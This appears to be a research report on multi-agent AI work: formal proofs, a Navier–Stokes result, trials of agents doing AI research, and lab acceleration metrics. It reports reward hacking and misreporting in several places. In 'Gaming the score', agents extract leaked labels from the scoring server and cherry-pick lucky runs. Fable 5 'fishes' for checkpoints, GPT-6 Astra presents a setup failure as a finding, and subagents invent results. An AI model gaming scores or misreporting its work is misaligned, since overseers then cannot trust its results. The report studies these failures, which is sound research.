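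In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished a mathematical proof in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic reported in September that the agents had written 13 million lines of Lean, using about 6 billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The final proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In several earlier failed attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts contributed about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform designed by the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University.

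Prove2Me keeps a *dependency graph*, which links each statement to the smaller statements that its proof relies on. Suppose theorem T follows from lemmas A and B. One agent can prove that A and B imply T while two others prove A and B. An agent can use A without knowing how it is proved, as long as the exact wording of A stays fixed. An agent that finds B too hard can split it further, and any agent looking for work can use the graph to find unproved statements that are ready. The graph also gives the team a memory outside any one agent's context. Prove2Me stores statements and proofs in separate files, which makes checking faster, and describes each statement in plain language so that agents can find and reuse it.

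A false statement in the graph could waste a lot of work because nobody can prove it, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, reviewers caught several false statements early and also caught bad estimates. In one case, an agent had expected a lemma to take days, but another agent noticed that it depended on a theorem rated at months.

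The only mathematics people wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally suggested priorities. But the agents followed a published proof, so they didn't have to discover why the theorem is true. They also built on Lean's large community library of mathematics and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. Although nobody had completed the formalization before, the run is therefore better evidence of how much work agents can do in a given time than of how hard a problem they can solve.

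Anthropic also ran a much smaller project, in which agents on three personal subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days. Because this was a different theorem, the result doesn't show how a smaller team would have done on Fermat's.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a rerun with 1,000 agents, made up of a lead that assigned work to 999 helpers. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and produced a proof one-seventh as long. This time no researcher steered them, and they didn't use Prove2Me. They submitted proofs to a shared Git repository, where a grader checked them, and used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. A database can handle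 a thousand users making changes at once, which avoids the queue that formed at Lin's shared file.

Anthropic had also tried teams of 100 agents on a single machine, but had to stop or restart more than half of those runs when the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. For the rerun it gave every agent its own virtual machine.

The difference in time between the two successful runs can't be attributed to team size alone. Dozens of agents took 11 days and 1,000 took a little over one, but the larger team had a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and started with much more of the work done. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones), the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas already proved in the 11-day run. Choosing good milestones and definitions is a large part of planning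 a formalization.

The token counts help separate these effects. The rerun was about nine times as fast because the team needed about a third of the tokens and produced them three times as quickly, at about 70 million an hour compared with 23 million. The saving in tokens probably owes more to the newer model and the supplied material than to the number of agents. Only the faster production looks like an effect of team size. If "dozens" means about 50, Anthropic used 20 times as many agents to produce tokens three times as fast. The agents may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean or for one another, or the newer model may have run at a different speed. Plotting a scaling curve would require an experiment like the one Trammell proposes, with the same model, tools and starting material for every team.

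### About 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a *singularity*, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and has finite energy when a smooth outside force acts on it.

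OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company organized the agents. On September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents also worked on an easier question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction), and solved it in about 50 hours.

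OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used its coding agent Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. During the run, it also switched the agents to a version of the model with more training. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

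The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. The agents therefore worked mostly on their own, unlike the small teams that debated every answer in controlled experiments. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million at that price, although OpenAI used a more capable model that had no public price.

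After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Unlike the Fermat teams, the agents worked without parts that Lean had already accepted, so they had to judge for themselves which unfinished ideas were promising. This makes the result the strongest evidence among these projects that a large collective can have great reach. It doesn't show that the collective had to be so large. The 100 agents on Euler and the 10,000 on Navier–Stokes worked on different problems, and the larger group started with the smaller group's solution. OpenAI's account doesn't say how a smaller group would have done on Navier–Stokes.

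People also played a larger part than one might assume from the number of agents. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and helped ideas spread. Researcher Dan Roberts compared this to a bumblebee cross-pollinating the groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). His colleague Sébastien Bubeck said the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't meaningfully contribute to the mathematics.

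Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the basic strategy to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already built singularities by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers. The prize problem requires a smooth force, but the combined force in their construction wasn't smooth. OpenAI's agents overcame that obstacle.

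### The dispute over private data

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems. With help from several AI models, they proved that a singularity can form in the Euler equations with a smooth external force, and they announced the result about 12 hours before OpenAI published its proof. They had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer.

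OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem, and that the proofs differ significantly. Its Euler result also concerns a different case, without an outside force. But OpenAI says it can't rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The dates leave this open, because by Willison's account the pair's breakthrough came on August 15, and OpenAI says it had been training the new model since August 28.

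TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists what would help to resolve whether two mathematicians' unpublished drafts influenced the model: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and whether it releases the agents' logs. If the drafts did influence the model, some of the capability that people attribute to 10,000 agents came from the pair's work.

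Even if the drafts played no part, the rumor was useful because it suggested to OpenAI that problems of this kind were now solvable and worth millions of dollars in computing. Willison wonders whether a rumor of an unpublished solution might now be enough to start a race to find it. A "country of geniuses" working alone would have to identify such problems without a hint.

### What one agent could do with the same budget

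All these projects divide into many parts, and a program can check much of the work. In theory, extra agents help most under these conditions. When the work didn't divide, as with the Linux kernel before Carlini brought in GCC, extra agents were useless. The checks also varied in quality. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, whereas a compiler can pass nearly all its tests and still produce slow code. Lin's browser had no complete test of its quality, and it ended up unfinished.

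None of the companies published a controlled comparison with a single agent on the same budget. This table gives estimates, based on the token counts, of how long a single agent might take if it wrote 100 tokens per second without a break.

| Project | Agents | Team's time | Output tokens | Writing time for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 140 million | 16 days |
| Fermat, August | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | 1.9 years |
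| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 2 billion | 7.6 months |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | 41 years |

A real agent would take longer because it also has to wait for its tools. Even so, Anthropic could easily run the comparison for the compiler. The 16 agents together wrote only about 116 tokens per second, so they must have spent most of their time reading, compiling and testing. Waiting 41 years for a single agent to work on Navier–Stokes is impractical, but OpenAI could give the same number of tokens to 1,000 agents and run them for about five weeks.

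If a single agent could eventually finish the job with the same number of tokens, the team gained only speed. If it could finish with far fewer, the team wasted effort on duplication and coordination. If it got stuck no matter how long it ran, the team could do work that a single agent could not.

According to Lin, a lone agent is likely to get stuck because it has to keep both the overall plan and the details in its context, and tends to lose track of one or the other. A swarm divides the work between planners, who never see the details, and workers, who never need the plan. Lin suspects that this division matters more than working in parallel. If he is right, a series of fresh sessions, run one at a time, could do as well as a swarm if they had the same roles and shared notes. A fair test should therefore compare the swarm with both that arrangement and one agent in a single long session.

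The companies would also have to repeat each project and publish the failures. OpenAI used about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes and announced only one other solution, for Euler. It moved agents away from the remaining Millennium problems before the run ended, so we can't tell whether 10,000 agents would have solved those too.

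## Trials of AI agents doing AI research

The milestones for automated AI research require agents that find better ways to train and study AI models. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, Epoch AI and several universities tested how well agents do this. The results depended heavily on whether the task was *outcome-gradable*, meaning that a program could score the result without expert judgment. In one such task, nine agents did much better than two human researchers. On open-ended questions without automatic scores, agents ran experiments competently but chose and interpreted them badly.

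### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents at Anthropic worked on the open AI safety problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The weaker model stands in for people who may in future have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are.

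The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was one with 4 billion. In the main dataset, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the student has to learn from them. The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

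The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The agents proposed ideas, trained models and analyzed the results without a fixed procedure. They posted findings on a shared forum, exchanged code and submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Within five days they reached a PGR of 0.97, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

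Most of the agents' ideas were simple. One, which scored 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher labeled most confidently, and then on all of them. Wen and colleagues call a few others "alien". One of these, which scored 0.75, checks each of the teacher's labels partly against the labels of examples that the strong model represents in a similar way. The student then trains on the half of the examples that do best on this check.

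The comparison with people favors the agents in two ways. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers also tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. But more than one idea supports the agents' lead. The five that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored between 0.62 and 0.93. Because the agents shared findings, these results aren't independent, and without a run by a single agent we can't tell how much the other eight added.

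Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. This project would not have compressed that far, because dividing its 800 hours among 800 agents gives each agent one hour, and a single training run could take nearly two.

### How the agents' ideas converged

The researchers compared two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent started with a different, loosely described research direction, while the other team had no assigned directions. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher PGR.

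To track the variety of ideas, the researchers had Claude sort them into 11 families, such as data filtering and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Raising 2 to the power of H gives an effective number of directions, much like the effective team size for agents that vote. For nine agents, this number is nine if each works on a different family and one if they all work on the same family. If seven agents work on self-training and the other two each try something different, H is about 1, so the effective number of directions is about two.

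Without assigned directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families of methods, including self-training, while the team with assigned directions stayed spread out. The forum may have encouraged the crowding, just as debate makes agents' answers more alike in short tasks. But Claude also had a strong bias of its own toward self-training. When the researchers had it write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the ideas clustered there too, and agents that worked from the pool did much worse.

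Part of the successful team's variety came from people, who supplied the list of directions. Each condition had only one team, so luck could explain some of the difference in PGR, though ideas also converged in the development runs.

Agents benefited from guidance on where to start, but not on how to work. A fixed sequence from proposal to full training made them rush into compute-heavy runs. Without it, they first tried a quick experiment that needed little compute. They did best when each had a local copy of everyone's findings, because they could come across useful results they wouldn't have known to search for.

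### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a second dataset, where the models judged answers to math questions, agents noticed that the most common answer was often right. On a third, where the models judged computer programs, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student.

The scoring server also leaked correct labels. An agent could find one by changing its prediction for a single example, resubmitting the rest unchanged and seeing whether the PGR rose. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. They also trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the version that happened to score best and used it to train the next one.

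None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

Adding agents makes lucky scores a bigger problem. A method that has no effect still gets a slightly different score each time it is tested. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best of nine will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above it. A larger team therefore has a greater need for a final test on data that none of its agents has used.

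Wen and colleagues ran such a test by applying two of the ideas to the math and programming datasets, changing only the ideas' settings. The best idea worked on both, so gaming can't explain all of its success. The second worked on math but failed on programming because it relied on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much worse for programming.

The researchers also tried a top-performing idea, which had scored a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that they measured the larger model's own preferences too crudely. One failure doesn't show that the other ideas would fail too, but discoveries made on a 4-billion-parameter model will speed up a lab only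 if they also work on its large models.

### Shadow evaluations of open-ended research

Much of AI research has no score to improve. To test agents on such work, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced *shadow evaluations* in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's authors review the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. The trial is part of CRUX, a program of long, real-world tests that began with building and publishing a phone app (*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026).

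The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to alert users of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, when a change in the data has made the model less accurate.

Each run had one lead agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, which could delegate work to subagents. Because the trial tested one agent with helpers, its results don't directly apply to a large collective. Each lead agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for model use, and access to GPUs and the open internet.

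The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried only a few warning signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. David Africa called the methods in the personality paper "bizarre" and thought the agent had settled on its results after the fact.

The engineering was much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve, but only one software bug needed a person to fix it. Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. In five cases a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and the lead agent caught all five, which is encouraging for larger teams.

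Kirgis and colleagues traced the rejections to five kinds of failure:

- *Judging quality.* The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated weak evidence as a finding. Their own reviews mostly returned "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright.
- *Solving problems creatively.* When reviews exposed a flaw in the research design, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" over time.
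- *Backtracking.* The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours. It then set out to show that none could work, and never started afresh in the days that remained.
- *Using resources.* Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- *Following instructions.* The agents gradually stopped obeying rules they had acknowledged at the start. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

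To check whether the model or the software around it was to blame, the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using a setting that coordinates several agents. This time the agents spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. They found a real dataset in which the data had changed, which the first agent had mostly done without. But their experiments were still too small to settle the question, and they contributed nothing new.

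The trial has weaknesses. It covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so we don't know how many would have failed too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments, which more time wouldn't have fixed.

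### Research work at Epoch AI

Newer models have similar weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of model capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the previous month's round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the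 models' abilities. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the round had 11 tasks and that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgment.

These are failings of single agents, but a collective could have them too. If one agent mistakes a faulty setup for a discovery and posts the result on a shared forum, other agents may build on it.

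### When a score is enough

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a technique for improving a trained model. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither agent had seen, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. After adjusting for how much Sol's technique slowed training, Owen and Bye credited it with 15% of the published method's gain. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

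Both agents repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckier results. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic's technology can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited the agent's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

Even models that had memorized the published method, or were given the paper, didn't match the method's score. This complicates the finding from the shadow evaluations that agents handled the engineering well but failed on judgment. Getting a known idea to work can itself take many small decisions about what to try next.

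The weak-to-strong agents probably did so much better partly because they could train a small model in under two hours and ask for a score as often as they liked. Under those conditions, an agent with poor judgment can make progress by trying many things.

An older study, *RE-Bench* by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compared human experts with AI models from 2024 on seven automatically scored machine-learning tasks, keeping the best of several attempts. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Most of the agents' attempts achieved almost nothing, but the agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people and occasionally found an excellent one.

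This strategy needs a score, but in open-ended research agents have to decide for themselves what would count as success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a test in which agents had 12 hours to develop their own experiments and metrics for 25 research problems. All five models fell short of the target.

These results will date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that such abilities are getting harder to measure. It is unclear how much of a leading lab's work is open-ended. If most progress comes from improving scores on known measures, agents could speed it up a great deal even if NeurIPS would still reject their papers.

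### Whether more copies can make up for weak judgment

Two rejected papers are weak evidence about what a hundred agents could do. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper one time in five would fail twice in a row 64% of the time, but 20 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. More attempts help only if they differ enough from each other and someone can recognize the good one.

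Copies could plausibly supply the variety if each had its own research direction. The TabPFN agent abandoned six approaches in 14 hours. Six agents, each told to stay with one of those approaches, could have spent days on each. That might prevent them from giving up too early, but it wouldn't stop all six from testing their ideas on small, artificial datasets.

Recognizing good work is the harder part. Wen and colleagues wonder whether research needs taste, if taste just means choosing directions that turn out well, or whether diversity is enough. It may be enough when there is a trustworthy score for the results, but otherwise choosing the best one takes the same judgment the agents lacked.

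In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

A shadow evaluation with teams of different sizes could settle the question. For each unpublished paper, researchers would give its research question to teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents, with the same budget per agent, and have every team select its best paper. Some teams would receive directions from people and others would choose their own. A single agent with 16 times the budget, restarted regularly with a fresh context, would show whether any gain came from the copies or from the extra computing. The original authors would grade all the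 papers without knowing which ones the teams had selected.

If a team's best paper improved as the team grew, and the team usually selected that paper, the added copies would be making up for weak judgment. If the best paper improved but the team selected a worse one, a person would still have to choose. If larger teams did better only with directions from people, people would still be supplying part of the judgment.

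In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave researchers either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A similar trial that varied the number of agents instead of the model could show how much extra copies add when a person supplies the judgment.

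Reviewers' time would be the main constraint on the larger experiment. Running 16 agents at $3,000 each would cost $48,000 per question, plus GPUs, but a thorough review takes an expert days, so reviewing 16 papers could take weeks. Testing the AI reviewers would take far less time and money. Before the original human papers became public, researchers could show them to the AI reviewers alongside the agents' rejected papers and see whether the reviewers could tell which were good.

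## What measurements of whole AI labs show

An AI lab is already a collective of people and agents, and we can measure it as one unit by comparing its inputs with its outputs. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Google published measurements of their own research, and METR published an assessment of Anthropic's. These measurements cover months of real work, so they come closer than any trial to what an acceleration test requires. Their main weakness is that each lab runs only once, so nobody can observe how far Anthropic, for example, would have got in the same year without agents.

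### Inputs, activity and outputs

A lab can measure its inputs, activity and output. Inputs are the tokens and hours that its agents use, activity is the code they write and the experiments they run, and output is how much better the lab's models become. Inputs are the easiest to count, but each stage is a poor guide to the next. An agent can run all night while it waits for a training job. A thousand extra experiments may test small variations of one idea. A model can gain points on benchmarks that resemble its training tasks without getting better at much else.

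*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over a lab's research. Five come from experiments, such as testing agents on research tasks or measuring how much less compute a given score requires each year. Two come from staff surveys. Three come from monitoring daily work: how researchers spend their time, how often AI-written work has defects, and how often an AI system tries to subvert the research. The last four come from company records: headcount, the uses of compute, compute's share of research spending, and a list of what agents may do without approval.

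They recommend combining the metrics, because any one of them can mislead. For example, the share of spending that goes to compute should rise as AI replaces staff. But the hypothetical lab in the section on definitions spends $20 billion a year on compute and $1 billion on researchers, so its share is already 95%, and firing every researcher would raise it only to 100%. Measuring how the lab uses its compute would be more informative. If it rented extra chips to double its number of agents, the share of its compute that runs them would rise from 10% to 18%.

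Measures of automation can also stay nearly flat while progress speeds up sharply. Chan and colleagues describe a lab that has automated most tasks but still depends on people for one, such as setting the direction of research. If agents do their share of the work almost instantly, then by Amdahl's law, raising that share from 95% to 99% makes research five times faster.

One of the 14 metrics compares people alone, AI alone, and people with AI on the same research tasks, which corresponds closely to the three speeds in Cotra's removal tests. But it measures each task separately, and a lab that does well on every task may still be bad at deciding which ones to do. Most of the other metrics describe automation that has already happened. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

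### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure means 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, summed across all agents running at once. That is about one agent per researcher, running around the clock. It is far short of the 40 agents per researcher in the hypothetical lab, let alone a country of geniuses.

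Agent hours are also a poor measure of work, because an agent may write much faster than a person or spend the hour waiting. OpenAI's spending figures suggest a much larger input. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. At the $50 per million output tokens implied by Willison's estimate for the Navier–Stokes run, $600 buys 12 million tokens. By Epoch AI's conversion, that is 50 days of human thought, rather than the three days implied by agent hours. The true number of output tokens must be lower, if only because the spending also covers the text agents read. Still, the estimated size of the "workforce" depends heavily on whether it is measured in hours or tokens.

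Growth in use is no easier to interpret. According to SmarterX, the median OpenAI researcher produced more than 50 times as much with the company's AI tools as in the previous November, and the median employee in a legal role produced 13 times as much. OpenAI's legal staff are unlikely to be getting through 13 times as much legal work, so we shouldn't assume that its researchers are getting through 50 times as much research.

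### From tokens to experiments

OpenAI also tracked activity. Its researchers contributed code faster, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. An *elasticity* describes how strongly activity rises with an input:

elasticity = ln(growth in experiments) / ln(growth in tokens)

Suppose a lab's researchers use 50 times as many tokens and run twice as many experiments. The elasticity is ln 2 / ln 50, or about 0.18, so using ten times as many tokens goes with running only 1.5 times as many experiments. Naam had this kind of gap in mind when he argued that the feedback from AI to AI research is weak.

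Such an elasticity could be too high or too low. OpenAI notes that its available compute has also grown significantly since 2025, and extra chips would allow more experiments even without agents, which makes the elasticity look too high. It could look too low because a count of experiments doesn't measure their quality. When chips limit the number of experiments, agents may still improve them by catching bugs or discarding bad ideas.

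OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every kind of use had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning still accounted for a very small fraction of the tokens.

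Agents may have considerable influence on planning even if it accounts for a small share of tokens, because a one-paragraph decision can lead to a million tokens of code. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In that respect, its lab resembles the weak-to-strong trial, in which people gave each agent a direction and the agents did the rest.

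### Success, interventions and the research intern

OpenAI had an AI system classify whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. The tasks were grouped by how long each would take a person, and success rates generally rose from January to July. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

These results probably overstate how well the agents perform. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which favors work that can be graded by outcome, the kind agents did best on in the research trials. Researchers also presumably don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail. But an intervention could be anything from a one-line clarification to an hour of repairs, so using an agent may still have saved most of a day on a successful task that needed an intervention.

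Based on its measurements, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows frequent interventions, because an intern works under direction. But the four-to-eight-hour tasks are much shorter than a few days, and OpenAI notes that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be much harder to reach if people still had to intervene every few hours.

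### A steady index at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the research with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives some of the evidence. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

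We can infer little about speed from the 88% figure. If agents made the other 12% of changes instantly but saved people no time on the rest, coding would be 1 / 0.88, or about 1.14, times as fast. If people also needed only a tenth of their former time on the changes they still worked on, it would be 1 / 0.088, or about 11, times as fast. The steady index is better evidence against acceleration because it measures output.

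In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models.

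The two accounts may not conflict. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own. AI can be a major factor in a lab's progress even if that progress is no faster than before, because other sources of progress may have weakened or ideas may have become harder to find. Anthropic excluded this situation from its acceleration threshold in July. Alternatively, the lab may have sped up since October. Kavukcuoglu pointed to a fast run of releases, but a company can release models more often by offering more versions at different prices and speeds. The October index is stronger evidence, though it is older.

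### Measuring acceleration with a trend line

Anthropic's acceleration threshold requires comparing the current pace of progress with an earlier one. One way to do this is to plot each model's score on a capability index against its date, fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, and divide the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 15 points a year before the breakpoint and by 30 after it, the slope ratio is 2. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

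A single model can change the ratio substantially. Suppose a lab releases a model every quarter, and each scores 4 points more than the last. Then one model scores 12 points more, perhaps because the lab trained an unusually large one, and later gains return to 4 points. If the second line has to start where the first one ends, the slope ratio is 3.0 after that model, 2.2 after the next, then 1.9 and 1.7. The lab sped up for only one quarter, but the ratio stays high for a year, as if the acceleration had lasted.

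Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. A single straight line best fit the fourth, which is based on the WeirdML V2 test. That test allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, conditions that labs have not emphasized in recent training. The scale of any index is also partly arbitrary, so a straight line on it doesn't mean that models' usefulness to researchers grows at a constant rate.

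Anthropic faced these problems in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports gains above the previous trend. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold because it attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

The timing partly supports Anthropic's decision. Staff got general access to the first early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the system card came out, so the model can have contributed little to its own leap, and any AI contribution must have come mainly from weaker models. Because of the same delay, the full effect of Mythos Preview on research would show up only in later models, so a company that waits for its index to confirm an acceleration will already be using the models that cause the next one.

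### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough study of a lab so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

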